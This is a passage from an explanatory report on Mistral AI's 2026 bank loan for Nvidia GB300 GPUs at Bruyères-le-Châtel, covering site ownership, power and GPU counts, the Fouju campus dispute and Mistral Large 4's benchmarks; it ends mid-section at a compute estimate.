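# Mistral's $830 million data center loan and its interest in custom AI chips

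## What Mistral announced in March and May 2026

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots and coding assistants, and sells them mainly to businesses and governments. On 30 March 2026 it announced its first debt financing. Seven banks had agreed to lend it $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia processors for a data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. At its summit in Paris on 28 May 2026, Mistral presented industrial work with Airbus and BMW. The same day its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that Mistral might design its own chips.

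Mistral announced the loan in March, and the chip remarks and industrial deals came in May. The banks lent the money for Nvidia hardware, two months before the CNBC interview. Many accounts confuse the two dates, which may lead a lender or official to conclude that the banks are paying for a Mistral chip or for the Airbus work.

### The company and its rented computers

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). According to Mistral's list of key dates, the company hired its first employee that June and released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September. By March 2026 it had about 860 staff.

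Mistral is best known for open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it on their own machines without using Mistral's computers. Most of the company's customers worked this way as late as August 2026, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). The company earns its revenue from services around the models. SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026) describes several, including tools for building custom models, a chatbot, a coding assistant, and Mistral Compute, which gives customers access to Nvidia hardware.

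Mistral was growing fast when the banks made the loan. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and contracts over a full year, passed $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. The Next Web reported a target of $1 billion by the end of the year. Mistral was still small compared with its American rivals; Quartz, citing CNBC, put its total funding at $2.9 billion at the time of the loan, against $180 billion for OpenAI and $59 billion for Anthropic.

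Until then, Mistral had rented most of its computing. According to The Next Web, it used Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave (an American company that specializes in renting out AI processors) to run its models and to give customers access to hardware. Renting lets a company start quickly and switch to better machines when its contract ends, but the company pays the provider's profit margin and depends on the provider for capacity when demand is high. A company that owns its machines has control over them and avoids paying that margin, but it has to pay for them even when they are idle.

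The change to ownership was gradual. Mistral launched Mistral Compute on 11 June 2025, more than nine months before the loan, so it was already selling computing capacity under its own name. Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* that Eclairion, a French specialist in densely packed data centers, built the site, and that the loan pays for the chips inside it. Some headlines wrongly suggest that the loan makes Mistral the builder of a data center.

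### The sequence of events

- February 2025: Mistral named Bruyères-le-Châtel as the site and Eclairion as its partner there.
- 30 March 2026: Mistral announced the loan, from Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, MUFG and Natixis CIB. It did not publish the terms.
- 28 May 2026: At the Paris summit Mistral presented its work with Airbus, BMW and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and a second, smaller data center at Les Ulis. Mensch made his remarks about chips to CNBC; Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), the company's own account of the day, does not mention them.
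- June 2026: The US government cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks. The episode alarmed European governments and companies that depend on American technology, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026).
- 21 July 2026: Microsoft committed a sum that Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal* puts only in the billions, partly for computing capacity in Europe.
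- 11 August 2026: Mistral announced advance sales of capacity for several years ahead. The buyers were ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM, and what they bought did not yet exist, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, pointed out.
- 8 September 2026: Mistral sold €3 billion of new shares in a round led by Samsung, a record for the company, as Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026) reported.
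- 6 October 2026: Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model, which it had trained in its own European data centers. The model became available for download on 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).
- 17 November 2026: Mensch told a conference in California that Mistral would not list its shares on a stock exchange this year but was "definitely getting ready for it", eNCA reported.

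The March reports disagree about when Bruyères-le-Châtel would open. Quartz and The Next Web, both relying on Reuters, gave the second quarter of 2026, while SiliconANGLE gave the second half of the year. The October announcement partly settles the question. Mistral trained its new model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, the same family as the chips in the loan, so it had at least that many running before October. It did not say at which site, and 3,800 is well short of the 13,800 in the loan.

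The loan does not fund two other projects that often appear in articles about it. One is a data center in Sweden, for which Mistral announced a €1.2 billion plan earlier in 2026. The other is a much larger campus near Paris, which Mistral announced in March with Nvidia, Bpifrance and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. The partners planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and operations by 2028.

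### Processors, training and inference

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images. Neural networks need much the same arithmetic, mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers, and most AI models now run on GPUs. The loan covers Nvidia's GB300, part of its Blackwell Ultra generation. Laurent and Quartz both count the 13,800 units as GPUs. SiliconANGLE describes a GB300 as one ordinary processor joined to two GPUs, which would put 27,600 GPUs in the same order. Comparisons of price or performance therefore depend on which unit the seller is counting.

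A cluster is a group of GPUs connected by a fast network and working on one job. Large models need clusters because they do not fit on a single chip. Mistral Large 3, the company's most advanced model at the time of the loan, has 675 billion parameters, which take up 675 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. A Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it takes three GPUs to hold the model and far more to train it.

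Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word. Providers usually quote prices per million tokens.

Training is the computation that produces a model. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. Software compares the prediction with the token that follows, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. The cluster repeats this over trillions of tokens. Each GPU handles a different share of the work, and all must combine their results before the next step can begin, so one slow chip or faulty cable can hold up thousands of GPUs.

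Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. The parameters no longer change, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses, compared with about six in training. One request therefore needs only a few GPUs for a short time, but requests arrive around the clock, and their number rises and falls with customers' working day.

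Mistral intends to use Bruyères-le-Châtel for both training and inference, which are very different for a lender. Inference brings in revenue as it runs, as does renting out the GPUs. A training run occupies the same machines for weeks or months and brings in nothing unless customers later pay for the resulting model.

### Megawatts

The industry measures data centers by electricity because power is often harder to obtain than floor space. IT power is the electricity available to the computers, in megawatts (MW). Cooling and electrical losses use additional power, so a site with 44 MW of IT power draws more than 44 MW from the grid. A megawatt is a rate of energy use, so computers that drew 44 MW around the clock would use about 385,000 megawatt-hours in a year.

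Mistral's announcements contain several such figures, and they describe very different things:

| Project or goal | Capacity | Date given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Les Ulis, for inference | 10 MW | Opening in the third quarter of 2026 | Mistral |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, with the chips from the loan | 44 MW | Opening in the second quarter or second half of 2026 | Quartz, SiliconANGLE |
| All of Mistral's European sites | 200 MW | End of 2027 | Quartz |
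| Mistral's longer-term plan | Up to 1,000 MW | 2030 | Mistral |
| Campus near Paris with MGX, Bpifrance and Nvidia | 1,400 MW | Operations by 2028 | The Next Web |

Bruyères-le-Châtel's 44 MW is a little over a fifth of the 2027 goal and less than a twentieth of the 2030 plan. That figure is the total for the site once the new chips are in place. Mistral has not said how much of it those chips will use, as Laurent notes, so dividing 44 MW by 13,800 does not reliably show how much power each chip needs.

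SiliconANGLE cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that 1,000 MW of computing capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build. At that rate, 44 MW would cost $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion, about three times the loan, which suggests that $830 million is only part of what the site costs. The comparison is rough because Huang sells the most expensive component and his estimate is for projects more than twenty times the size.

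### Debt and equity

A company can raise money by borrowing it (debt) or by selling shares in itself (equity). A lender gets its money back with interest on fixed dates, and gets no more even if the company becomes ten times as valuable. A shareholder has no right to repayment, but the shares gain value if the company does well. If the company fails, shareholders are paid last and usually get nothing.

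Mistral both borrowed money and sold shares in 2026. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The investors in that round together received at most a seventh of the company. The March loan did not reduce the existing owners' stakes, but Mistral has to repay it whether or not the data center is busy. A lender therefore looks at contracts and cash, while a shareholder may be content with growth.

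Several institutions have more than one interest in the project. BNP Paribas and Bpifrance lent money in March and, as existing shareholders, also took part in the September share sale. HSBC is a lender and a customer. Nvidia supplies the chips and owns shares in Mistral. None of this is improper, and a bank's lending and investment departments may well decide separately. But a bank that also holds shares in Mistral or relies on its software can have reasons to lend beyond the interest it will earn, so the participation of these seven lenders is weaker evidence that the loan is safe than it would be if none of them had other ties to the company.

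### What a judge of the project has to find out

The decisions build on one another, and a weakness in an early one carries through to the rest. A lender, official, customer or reporter needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the site have a finished building and enough electricity, and when can the machines start work?
2. How much computing do 13,800 GPUs provide, and is that enough for what Mistral wants to do with them?
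3. Can the data center earn enough to repay the banks before the chips lose their value, and who bears the loss if it cannot?
4. Which customers have committed to pay for the capacity, for how long, and how easily could they withdraw?
5. At what volume would a chip of Mistral's own be cheaper than buying from Nvidia, and could Mistral reach it?
6. Do the agreements with Airbus and BMW bring in steady revenue, or are they mostly joint development whose value is still unproven?
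7. How much independence does Europe gain from a French data center that runs on American chips, when one of Mistral's largest customers for computing is Microsoft?

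## Finding a building and electricity

A company that wants to run thousands of GPUs can build a data center, lease a finished hall and install its own machines there, or rent machines that another company has installed. Mistral mostly rented machines until 2025. At Bruyères-le-Châtel, it leases space from Eclairion and buys the machines itself.

### Build, lease or rent

Building a new data center gives the most control but takes the longest. Mistral, for example, plans a large campus with MGX, Bpifrance and Nvidia at Fouju, southeast of Paris. École polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) dates the announcement to 19 May 2025. The local authority's timeline, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), puts the first buildings in service in early 2028, more than two and a half years later.

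Building a data center is also expensive. *Projet Campus IA* (2026), an unsigned summary of the planning file by opponents of the campus, gives a cost of €12 billion to €15 billion for data centers with 848 MW of IT power, excluding the computers, or €14 million to €18 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 44 MW building would cost €620 million to €780 million, about as much as the whole March loan.

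A tenant avoids that expense and can move in sooner if the landlord already has permits and a grid connection, as Eclairion did. *Vive la révolution* (2025), a site visit by the trade publication DCD that BeBeez reposted, dates the deal to summer 2024, when the French government was asking data center companies to help keep Mistral's computing in France. "No one else in France could find 40MW in 2025," Charles Huot, Eclairion's head of development, told DCD. Huot was promoting the site, but the schedule at Fouju supports his claim, since the first large block of power there is not due until the end of 2027.

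Renting the machines as well would have been even faster and would have required no loan. Mistral chose to own the chips, but it still depends on Eclairion for the building, cooling and power. If Mistral stopped paying, the banks would need Eclairion's agreement to enter the hall and run the GPUs or take them away.

### Who owns what at Bruyères-le-Châtel

Eclairion owns and runs the data center, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026). Data Center Map's directory entry, *Eclairion Bruyères-le-Châtel*, lists Mistral as a tenant. Linklaters, the lenders' law firm, calls the site "Mistral AI's data centre", which could be misread to mean that Mistral owns it, but the firm says the loan covers the installation, operation and maintenance of the GPUs.

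Eclairion belongs to HPC Group, an investment firm that started in hospitality. The fund manager Tikehau Capital has put €160 million into it, according to DCD's *French data center firm Eclairion raises 50m, hosts Mistral AI cluster*. Another investor, Omnes, explains in *How Eclairion Paved the Way for Tomorrow's Data Centers* (2026) that Eclairion builds modules on demand and spends money as customers sign contracts. This limits the risk of building halls that stay empty. But Mistral takes all the power in the first phase, so Eclairion depends heavily on one tenant. Eclairion also has much bigger plans elsewhere, including a possible 350 MW site on the Rhône that BeBeez describes. A lender to Mistral should therefore also look at the landlord's finances.

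The ownership of the land and the grid connection is less clear. DCD describes a four-hectare site but doesn't name the landowner. Enedis, which runs most of France's local electricity networks, operates the two substations that supply Mistral's part of the site. Huot told DCD that Mistral would take all the power Eclairion had, which suggests that Eclairion holds the right to draw that power and supplies it to Mistral under the lease.

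### What happened to Fluidstack

The original plan included an intermediary, Fluidstack, a cloud provider founded in London that rents out GPUs. In February 2025, Fluidstack signed a multi-year agreement with Eclairion to host Mistral's cluster, BeBeez reported. In March, Fluidstack announced that it would build Europe's largest GPU supercomputer there for Mistral.

On 18 March 2026, twelve days before Mistral announced the loan, Bloomberg reported that Fluidstack had dropped a €10 billion project at Bosquel in northern France, which is unrelated to Mistral's cluster. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), which summarizes the Bloomberg report, adds that Fluidstack also left a second project, south of Paris, with Mistral and Eclairion. Fluidstack's departure from Bruyères-le-Châtel is therefore better supported than a social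 media rumor, though accounts that mention only Bosquel make it look like one. Fluidstack was moving its resources to the United States, where it had a $50 billion agreement with Anthropic.

There is much less evidence for the other half of the social media claim, that Mistral then stepped in to save the cluster. After its 2025 visit, DCD had already named Scaleway, a French cloud company, as the supplier of Mistral's hardware, so Fluidstack was not the only possible partner. A loan from seven banks also takes months to arrange, so Mistral had probably decided to buy the chips well before Bloomberg's report, though it could have known of Fluidstack's plans before the report too. Laurent noted that Mistral did not mention its industrial partners when it announced the loan.

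A lender would want to know who holds the hosting agreement now. Fluidstack signed the 2025 contract with Eclairion. If Fluidstack has left, Mistral needs either a transfer of that contract or a new one, and the lease should last at least as long as the loan.

### Racks, cooling and the grid connection

Eclairion's site uses steel platforms instead of a conventional computer hall. It has four platforms of 2,500 square meters each, designed to carry containers full of equipment. Mistral's share in the 2025 plan was two platforms with 66 containers. Each container had 20 racks (the cabinets that hold the computers) and drew 600 kilowatts (kW), for a total of 39.6 MW.

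That averages 30 kW per rack, far below what Nvidia's densest systems need. A GB300 rack with 72 GPUs draws well over 100 kW, so a 600 kW container can power only four or five of them. Eclairion advertises support for racks of 30 to 200 kW, which covers the GB300. Air cannot practically remove that much heat from one cabinet. Each container connects to a liquid cooling system beside the platforms. When DCD visited, workers were digging up tarmac under a platform to make room for new transformers, which were 30 centimeters bigger than older models.

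The reported power figures do not quite match. DCD reported 40 MW from the two Enedis substations, but the loan announcement gives 44 MW for the computers alone, and cooling needs additional power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the site's total electricity use divided by the computers' use. The first building at Fouju has a design PUE of 1.24. At that ratio, 44 MW of IT power requires about 55 MW from the grid.

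One possible explanation is the 60 MW that Eclairion (2024) was already advertising for the site, which would be enough. Another is the additional 60 MW that DCD reported would arrive by 2027 through RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage network, although Eclairion intended it for other customers. The grid connection agreement would show which explanation is right, and any lender relying on full use of the GPUs should ask to see it.

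### What the electricity costs

France is a good place to buy power for computers. Nuclear plants supply 60 to 75 percent of its electricity on a given day, hydro, wind and solar provide most of the rest, and the country exported 90 terawatt-hours in 2024. DCD describes Mistral's supply as renewable, which can only refer to the contract, since the electricity comes from the same grid everyone else uses.

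Power is harder to get than these figures suggest. A report to the government by the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages (2026), a working group on digital technology and electrification, cites RTE's view that France has surplus generating capacity, but lists slow grid connections, complex procedures and uncertain taxes as obstacles for data centers. The network is the tighter limit around Paris, where DRIEAT's *Instruction des demandes d’agrément relatives aux centres de données* (2026), guidance from the regional planning agency, describes access to both electricity and land as strained. A site with a working connection is therefore worth more than the national surplus implies.

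Mistral's electricity price is not public. The best available reference is €42 per megawatt-hour, the fixed rate at which the state-owned utility EDF sold part of its nuclear output under the ARENH scheme. That scheme ended at the end of 2025, and DCD expected prices to rise afterwards. The rate also excludes network charges and taxes, so the results below are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

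| Assumption | Electricity per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 44 MW, computers only, €42 | 385 GWh | €16 million |
| With cooling at a PUE of 1.24, €42 | 478 GWh | €20 million |
| With cooling, at twice the price | 478 GWh | €40 million |

The figures in all three rows are calculated as if the computers draw full power all year, though they will actually draw slightly less. Even the highest figure is small compared with the €722 million loan. If the chips cost the full amount of the loan and lose their value evenly over five years, they lose about €12 million in value each month they sit idle, as much as seven months of electricity costs at the lower price. Mistral can therefore afford to pay somewhat more per megawatt-hour to start earlier.

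A long contract would still protect Mistral from price swings. Data4, another data center company, signed a 12-year contract for a 40 MW share of EDF's nuclear fleet. EDF expects that share to yield about 230 GWh a year. A data center drawing a constant 40 MW would use 350 GWh, so it would have to get the rest elsewhere. On the same terms, Mistral would need a share of about 67 MW to cover its computers' annual consumption, and even then output would not always match demand hour by hour.

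### Les Ulis and Borlänge

Mistral has followed the same approach at its next two sites, where other companies provide the buildings.

Les Ulis, the 10 MW inference site, is also south of Paris. A few days after the Paris summit, Digital Realty, a large American data center company, announced that it would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster at its Paris South campus (Alsop, 2026, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*). The size, area and timing match, so these are very probably the same 10 MW and should not be added together. The announcement promised customers quick responses and local data (Režić, 2026, *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty*). Being close to users matters more for inference than for training, although Data4's strategy director told DCD that few AI applications benefit much from it yet.

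In Sweden, Mistral is leasing capacity from EcoDataCenter at Borlänge as part of a €1.2 billion investment, according to BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026). The headline mistakenly gives the amount in dollars; €1.2 billion is about $1.42 billion. By Jensen Huang's estimate of building costs, that would pay for 24 to 28 MW, including buildings and computers.

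### The campus at Fouju

The Fouju site would be much larger. The partners' project company, Campus IA, plans about a dozen data centers on farmland near a village of 650 people. The computers would use about 850 MW, compared with 44 MW at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The 1,400 MW in most headlines is the eventual size of the grid connection.

RTE agreed in January to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029, the first contract under a fast-track procedure for large sites (RTE, 2026). The developers have hired the construction group Eiffage to build a substation and shared infrastructure for more than €120 million (Pattanaik, 2026, *Eiffage wins $140m contract to build power substation for Campus AI site*). The local authority's timeline shows environmental permits on 29 July 2026, a building permit on 28 August and construction starting in September. Mistral became the site's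 first customer on 1 June, when it reserved up to 200 MW.

Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, a June 2026 report by the news agency AFP, quotes people who moved to Fouju for the quiet and fear years of construction. The environmental group FNE 77 is more worried about pollution from 613 backup generators, which need regular testing, and about persistent chemicals from 680 cooling units. In parliament, the MP Arnaud Bonnet called the one-month public inquiry botched, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Implantation d'un datacenter en Seine-et-Marne*.

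The regional environmental authority, the MRAe, called the scale of the project "extraordinary". According to *Projet Campus IA*, it asked for a deeper study of the impacts and observed that if the developers had declared the whole campus in a single file, it would have counted as a Seveso site, the European category for places with a risk of major industrial accidents. The permits instead treat the data centers separately. This is probably the most serious criticism, because it concerns how the developers presented the project and does not depend on a forecast.

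The developers replied that data centers have not been scientifically shown to affect the health of people nearby, and that they will comply with the rules on electromagnetic fields. The first phase will use no water for cooling, and they expect 300 to 500 permanent jobs. The mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, supports the campus, which would be 2.8 kilometers from the village and bring in millions of euros a year, compared with the village's annual budget of €650,000. He acknowledged that there is no plan to reuse all the waste heat.

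Some of the numbers in this argument are wrong. *Projet Campus IA* states that the refrigerant warms the climate 14,800 times as much as carbon dioxide, but the accepted figure is below ten. *Projet Campus IA* and AFP both compare the campus's electricity use to that of 200,000 homes, but the 10.5 terawatt-hours a year in the planning file would supply roughly two million.

By 9 October opponents had filed five legal challenges, according to Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir, le paradoxe énergétique du projet Mistral* (2026), an opinion column hostile to them. In France, a challenge does not normally suspend a permit, so work can continue, but banks are often reluctant to lend until the courts rule.

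Nothing similar is known to have happened at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Huot told DCD that Eclairion had won local councils' support by working with politicians over several years. That is the company's own account. The site is also far smaller and lies next to an existing nuclear research center, which may also have helped.

### How much of the 200 MW is running

Mistral's target for the end of 2027 covers all its European sites together. The 200 MW that Mistral has reserved at Fouju doesn't count toward it, because the first buildings there are due in early 2028.

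Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis provide 54 MW, and the estimate above for Borlänge brings the total to about 80 MW. To reach 200 MW, Mistral would have to find about 120 MW more in little more than a year. Eclairion's additional 60 MW would cover half of that if Mistral could get it, but in 2025 Eclairion already had a queue of other customers. Money may also be a constraint. According to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026), the whole investment program in France and Sweden comes to €4 billion, which at Huang's rate would pay for 77 to 92 MW. It would pay for more if landlords covered the buildings, but probably not 200 MW.

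Mistral's current operating capacity is less certain. In May, w.media described Bruyères-le-Châtel as an existing 40 MW training site. Around June, NVIDIA wrote that Mistral's first deployment was operational but that the 44 MW data center was still under construction. Both accounts could be true if an early cluster was already working while Mistral installed the chips bought with the loan. If that work is complete and Les Ulis opened on time, Mistral has 54 MW in service, a little over a quarter of the target.

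Mistral's capacity figure for the end of 2027 will depend partly on what it counts. It has already reserved more than 200 MW if Fouju is included, but a customer who needs computing in 2027 can use only the capacity connected to working machines.

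## Sizing the cluster and putting it to work

Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly as a complete rack, the NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). Mistral uses this version, and its storage supplier, VAST Data (2026), describes the project as one of Europe's largest GB300 NVL72 deployments. Each rack has a known GPU count and power draw, so outsiders can check Mistral's GPU total against its megawatt figure.

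### How the racks work together

A rack contains 18 compute trays, flat drawers with four GPUs and two CPUs each. Nine more trays hold switches, which connect every GPU in the rack to every other over copper cables, using a technology Nvidia calls NVLink. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second through these links, fast enough for software to use the 72 GPUs almost as a single processor with 20 terabytes of memory.

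Fiber-optic cables connect the racks, and each GPU can send about 100 gigabytes a second over them, a ninth of the speed inside the rack. Buyers choose between InfiniBand, a supercomputer technology, and Ethernet, the standard in most data centers. CoreWeave uses InfiniBand to connect as many as 110,000 GPUs, according to an NVIDIA article on the older GB200 racks. Vultr, another cloud provider, chose Ethernet for the liquid-cooled GB300 racks it is getting from HPE (2026).

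The difference in speed affects how engineers divide a training job. Mistral Large 4, the company's newest large model, uses a mixture-of-experts design. Most of its parameters belong to many small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so each token's data moves between GPUs many times on its way through the model. Engineers try to keep that traffic inside a rack. Different racks can then work on separate batches of text and combine their results once per training step.

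Hardware breaks often at this scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. At the same failure rate, a job on 3,800 GPUs would stop nearly twice a day. Engineers therefore save copies of the model regularly, so that work can resume from the latest one.

Mistral's own staff now deal with many of these failures. At the Paris summit in May, chief technology officer Timothée Lacroix described "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers" to reach full training speed, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI* (2026). Mistral already had experience with the hardware from renting GB200 racks from CoreWeave, where Lacroix saw training speed double for dense models (those without experts) before any tuning.

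### What 44 MW can power

At 72 GPUs per rack, 13,800 GPUs would fill 191.7 racks, so the order is probably for 192 racks, or 13,824 GPUs, rounded down for the announcement.

If the 44 MW served only these GPUs, each would have about 3.2 kW, far more than it needs. Manufacturers specify roughly 132 to 140 kW for a full GB300 rack, or 1.8 to 1.9 kW per GPU including its share of the rack's CPUs and switches. The 192 racks together would draw 25 to 27 MW, which leaves 17 to 19 MW for something else.

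Storage, ordinary servers and the network between racks might use another 10 percent, or about 3 MW. The 44 MW may also have to cover cooling. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* calls it compute capacity, which should exclude cooling, while BeBeez calls it powered capacity, which might include it. Even with cooling at the ratio planned for Fouju, the GB300s and their supporting equipment would need only 34 to 37 MW, so the site probably also houses other GPUs.

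The 13,800 chips are individual GPUs, which is also how Linklaters counts them. If each chip were a module with two GPUs, as SiliconANGLE's description implied, the order would fill 383 racks and draw more than 50 MW, which is too much for the site.

### Why some reports give 18,000 GPUs

The 18,000 figure predates the loan. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* reported 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips in Essonne, the department that includes Bruyères-le-Châtel. In an account of its 2025 visit, which BeBeez reposted, DCD identified the chips as GB200s and expected them to start operating by the end of that year. In June 2026, three months after the loan, NVIDIA wrote that Mistral's first deployment was already operating with "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems".

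18,000 GPUs would fill exactly 250 racks. At about 120 kW each, GB200 racks would draw 30 MW, which fits within the 40 MW that Eclairion originally planned to supply. If "systems" meant modules with two GPUs, the racks would need 60 MW, which exceeds that supply. The site also can't hold 18,000 GB200s alongside the 13,800 GB300s, because together they would draw at least 55 MW.

Mistral most likely changed its 2025 plan for 18,000 GB200s, installing the first part and taking the rest as GB300s when the newer generation became available. With 13,800 GB300s, the remaining 4,200 would be GB200s, close to the 3,800 GPUs that Mistral used to train Large 4. The combined racks would draw 32 to 34 MW, or 36 to 37 MW with storage and networking, which fits within 44 MW. NVIDIA would then have repeated the total from the 2025 plan and applied the older product's name to all of it.

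No company has confirmed this, and the match between 4,200 and 3,800 could be a coincidence. A lender could check by counting the racks. There should be about 250, including 192 GB300 racks.

| Figure | Where it appears | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 13,800 GB300 GPUs | Linklaters, CRN, BeBeez | Chips that the loan pays for |
| 18,000 GB200 GPUs | BeBeez (2025), NVIDIA | Original plan, later split between two generations |
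| 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs | Mistral | Part of the total, used to train Large 4 |
| 40 MW | BeBeez (2025), VentureBeat | Original power supply to Mistral's part of the site |
| 44 MW | CRN, BeBeez (2026), NVIDIA | Capacity with the GB300s in place |

### When the site began operating

Lacroix said at the summit that the Bruyères-le-Châtel site was training models by early 2026, before the loan and before the second-quarter target that Linklaters and CRN give for the new chips. The start date therefore depends on which machines a report describes.

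A timeline in Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud* gives more detail, although it does not name the site:

- July 2025: The first GB200 racks arrived.
- December 2025: The first GB300s arrived, while an early version of Mistral's software was running on the GB200s.
- February 2026: The GB200s went into regular service.
- March 2026: Mistral admitted its first outside customers.

This fits Lacroix's account and puts the first cluster about two months behind the schedule that DCD reported in 2025.

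It is harder to tell when the GB300s entered service. NVIDIA described the 44 MW data center as still under construction in June. VAST Data's announcement in late May shows that the deployment was in progress, but not how many racks were working. Mistral may have started some GB300s on time, but nothing public shows that all 13,800 were in service by the end of the second quarter, and NVIDIA's description suggests that they were not.

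The December delivery also came three months before Mistral announced the loan. Either Mistral first paid for those GB300s another way, or they belong to a separate order. The banks should have acceptance certificates, which record how many GPUs passed their tests and when. The certificates would show which machines the loan covers and when they began to work.

### Where Mistral trained Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is so far the main result of the company's move to its own machines. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Mistral ran the public preview on the same infrastructure it had used for training.

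Mistral did not name the site, but Bruyères-le-Châtel is the only good candidate. Les Ulis, Mistral's inference site, was not due to open until the third quarter of 2026, and the company was already working on Large 4 by late May. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, expected at the time to release the model during the summer. VentureBeat describes Borlänge as a project that runs through 2027 and will use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. At Bruyères-le-Châtel, the 3,800 GPUs would fill 53 racks.

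Mistral's announcement used the plural "datacenters", so the company may have done part of the work elsewhere. "Grace Blackwell" also covers the GB200 and the GB300, so Large 4 does not prove that the chips financed by the loan were working.

The previous model, Mistral Large 3, had 41 billion active parameters. Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, according to Nvidia's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. The new cluster had only a quarter more GPUs but about 3.2 times the peak speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

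### How good the model is

Large 4 is among the better open-weight models, especially at programming, but it is far behind the best closed ones. The table gives results from around 29 October 2026, when Mistral released the weights, reported by Mistral and by Cornelißen (2026) in *Mistral Large 4*.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Best other open-weight model listed | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
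| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (many tests combined) | 26 | 32 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3) | 58 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (program changes good enough to accept) | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks at a command line) | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | not listed |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | not listed |

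The highest score on the Intelligence Index was 59, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, is independent of Mistral, so its result deserves more weight than Mistral's claim to have the best open-weight model for coding. That claim rests on leads of about one percentage point. The lead on Terminal-Bench was also likely to be short-lived, because Cornelißen reported that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to release an open model with a score of 67 percent by 4 November.

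Human graders rated Large 4 more favorably. In the data company Surge's blind comparisons of programming answers, they preferred it to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 64 percent of the time, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 percent of the time, and to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22 percent of the time.

The model improved quickly on some tests after the preview. Three more weeks of training raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28 to 41 percent. But its score on Artificial Analysis's coding index fell from 49.8 percent in the preview announcement to 48 percent in the October release. The preview figure was the average of three tests, including Terminal-Bench. If the index still works that way, the average of the other two must have fallen from about 61 to 52 percent. Mistral published the earlier scores before the evaluator publicly launched the test software, so a change in measurement may explain some of the difference.

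Efficiency may matter as much as quality to a company that pays for its own GPUs. Large 4 matched GLM-5.3 on the coding index while using 47 percent fewer tokens per task. Cornelißen also cites documentation for SGLang, a program for running models, which recommends running the compressed version of Large 4 on four GB300s. One rack could therefore hold 18 copies, each serving many users at once.

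### How much computation the training took

Mistral has not published how much computation it used. The two common ways to estimate it both depend on numbers that Mistral has not disclosed.

The first method starts with the hardware:

Operations = number of GPUs × peak speed per GPU × share of that speed achieved × time

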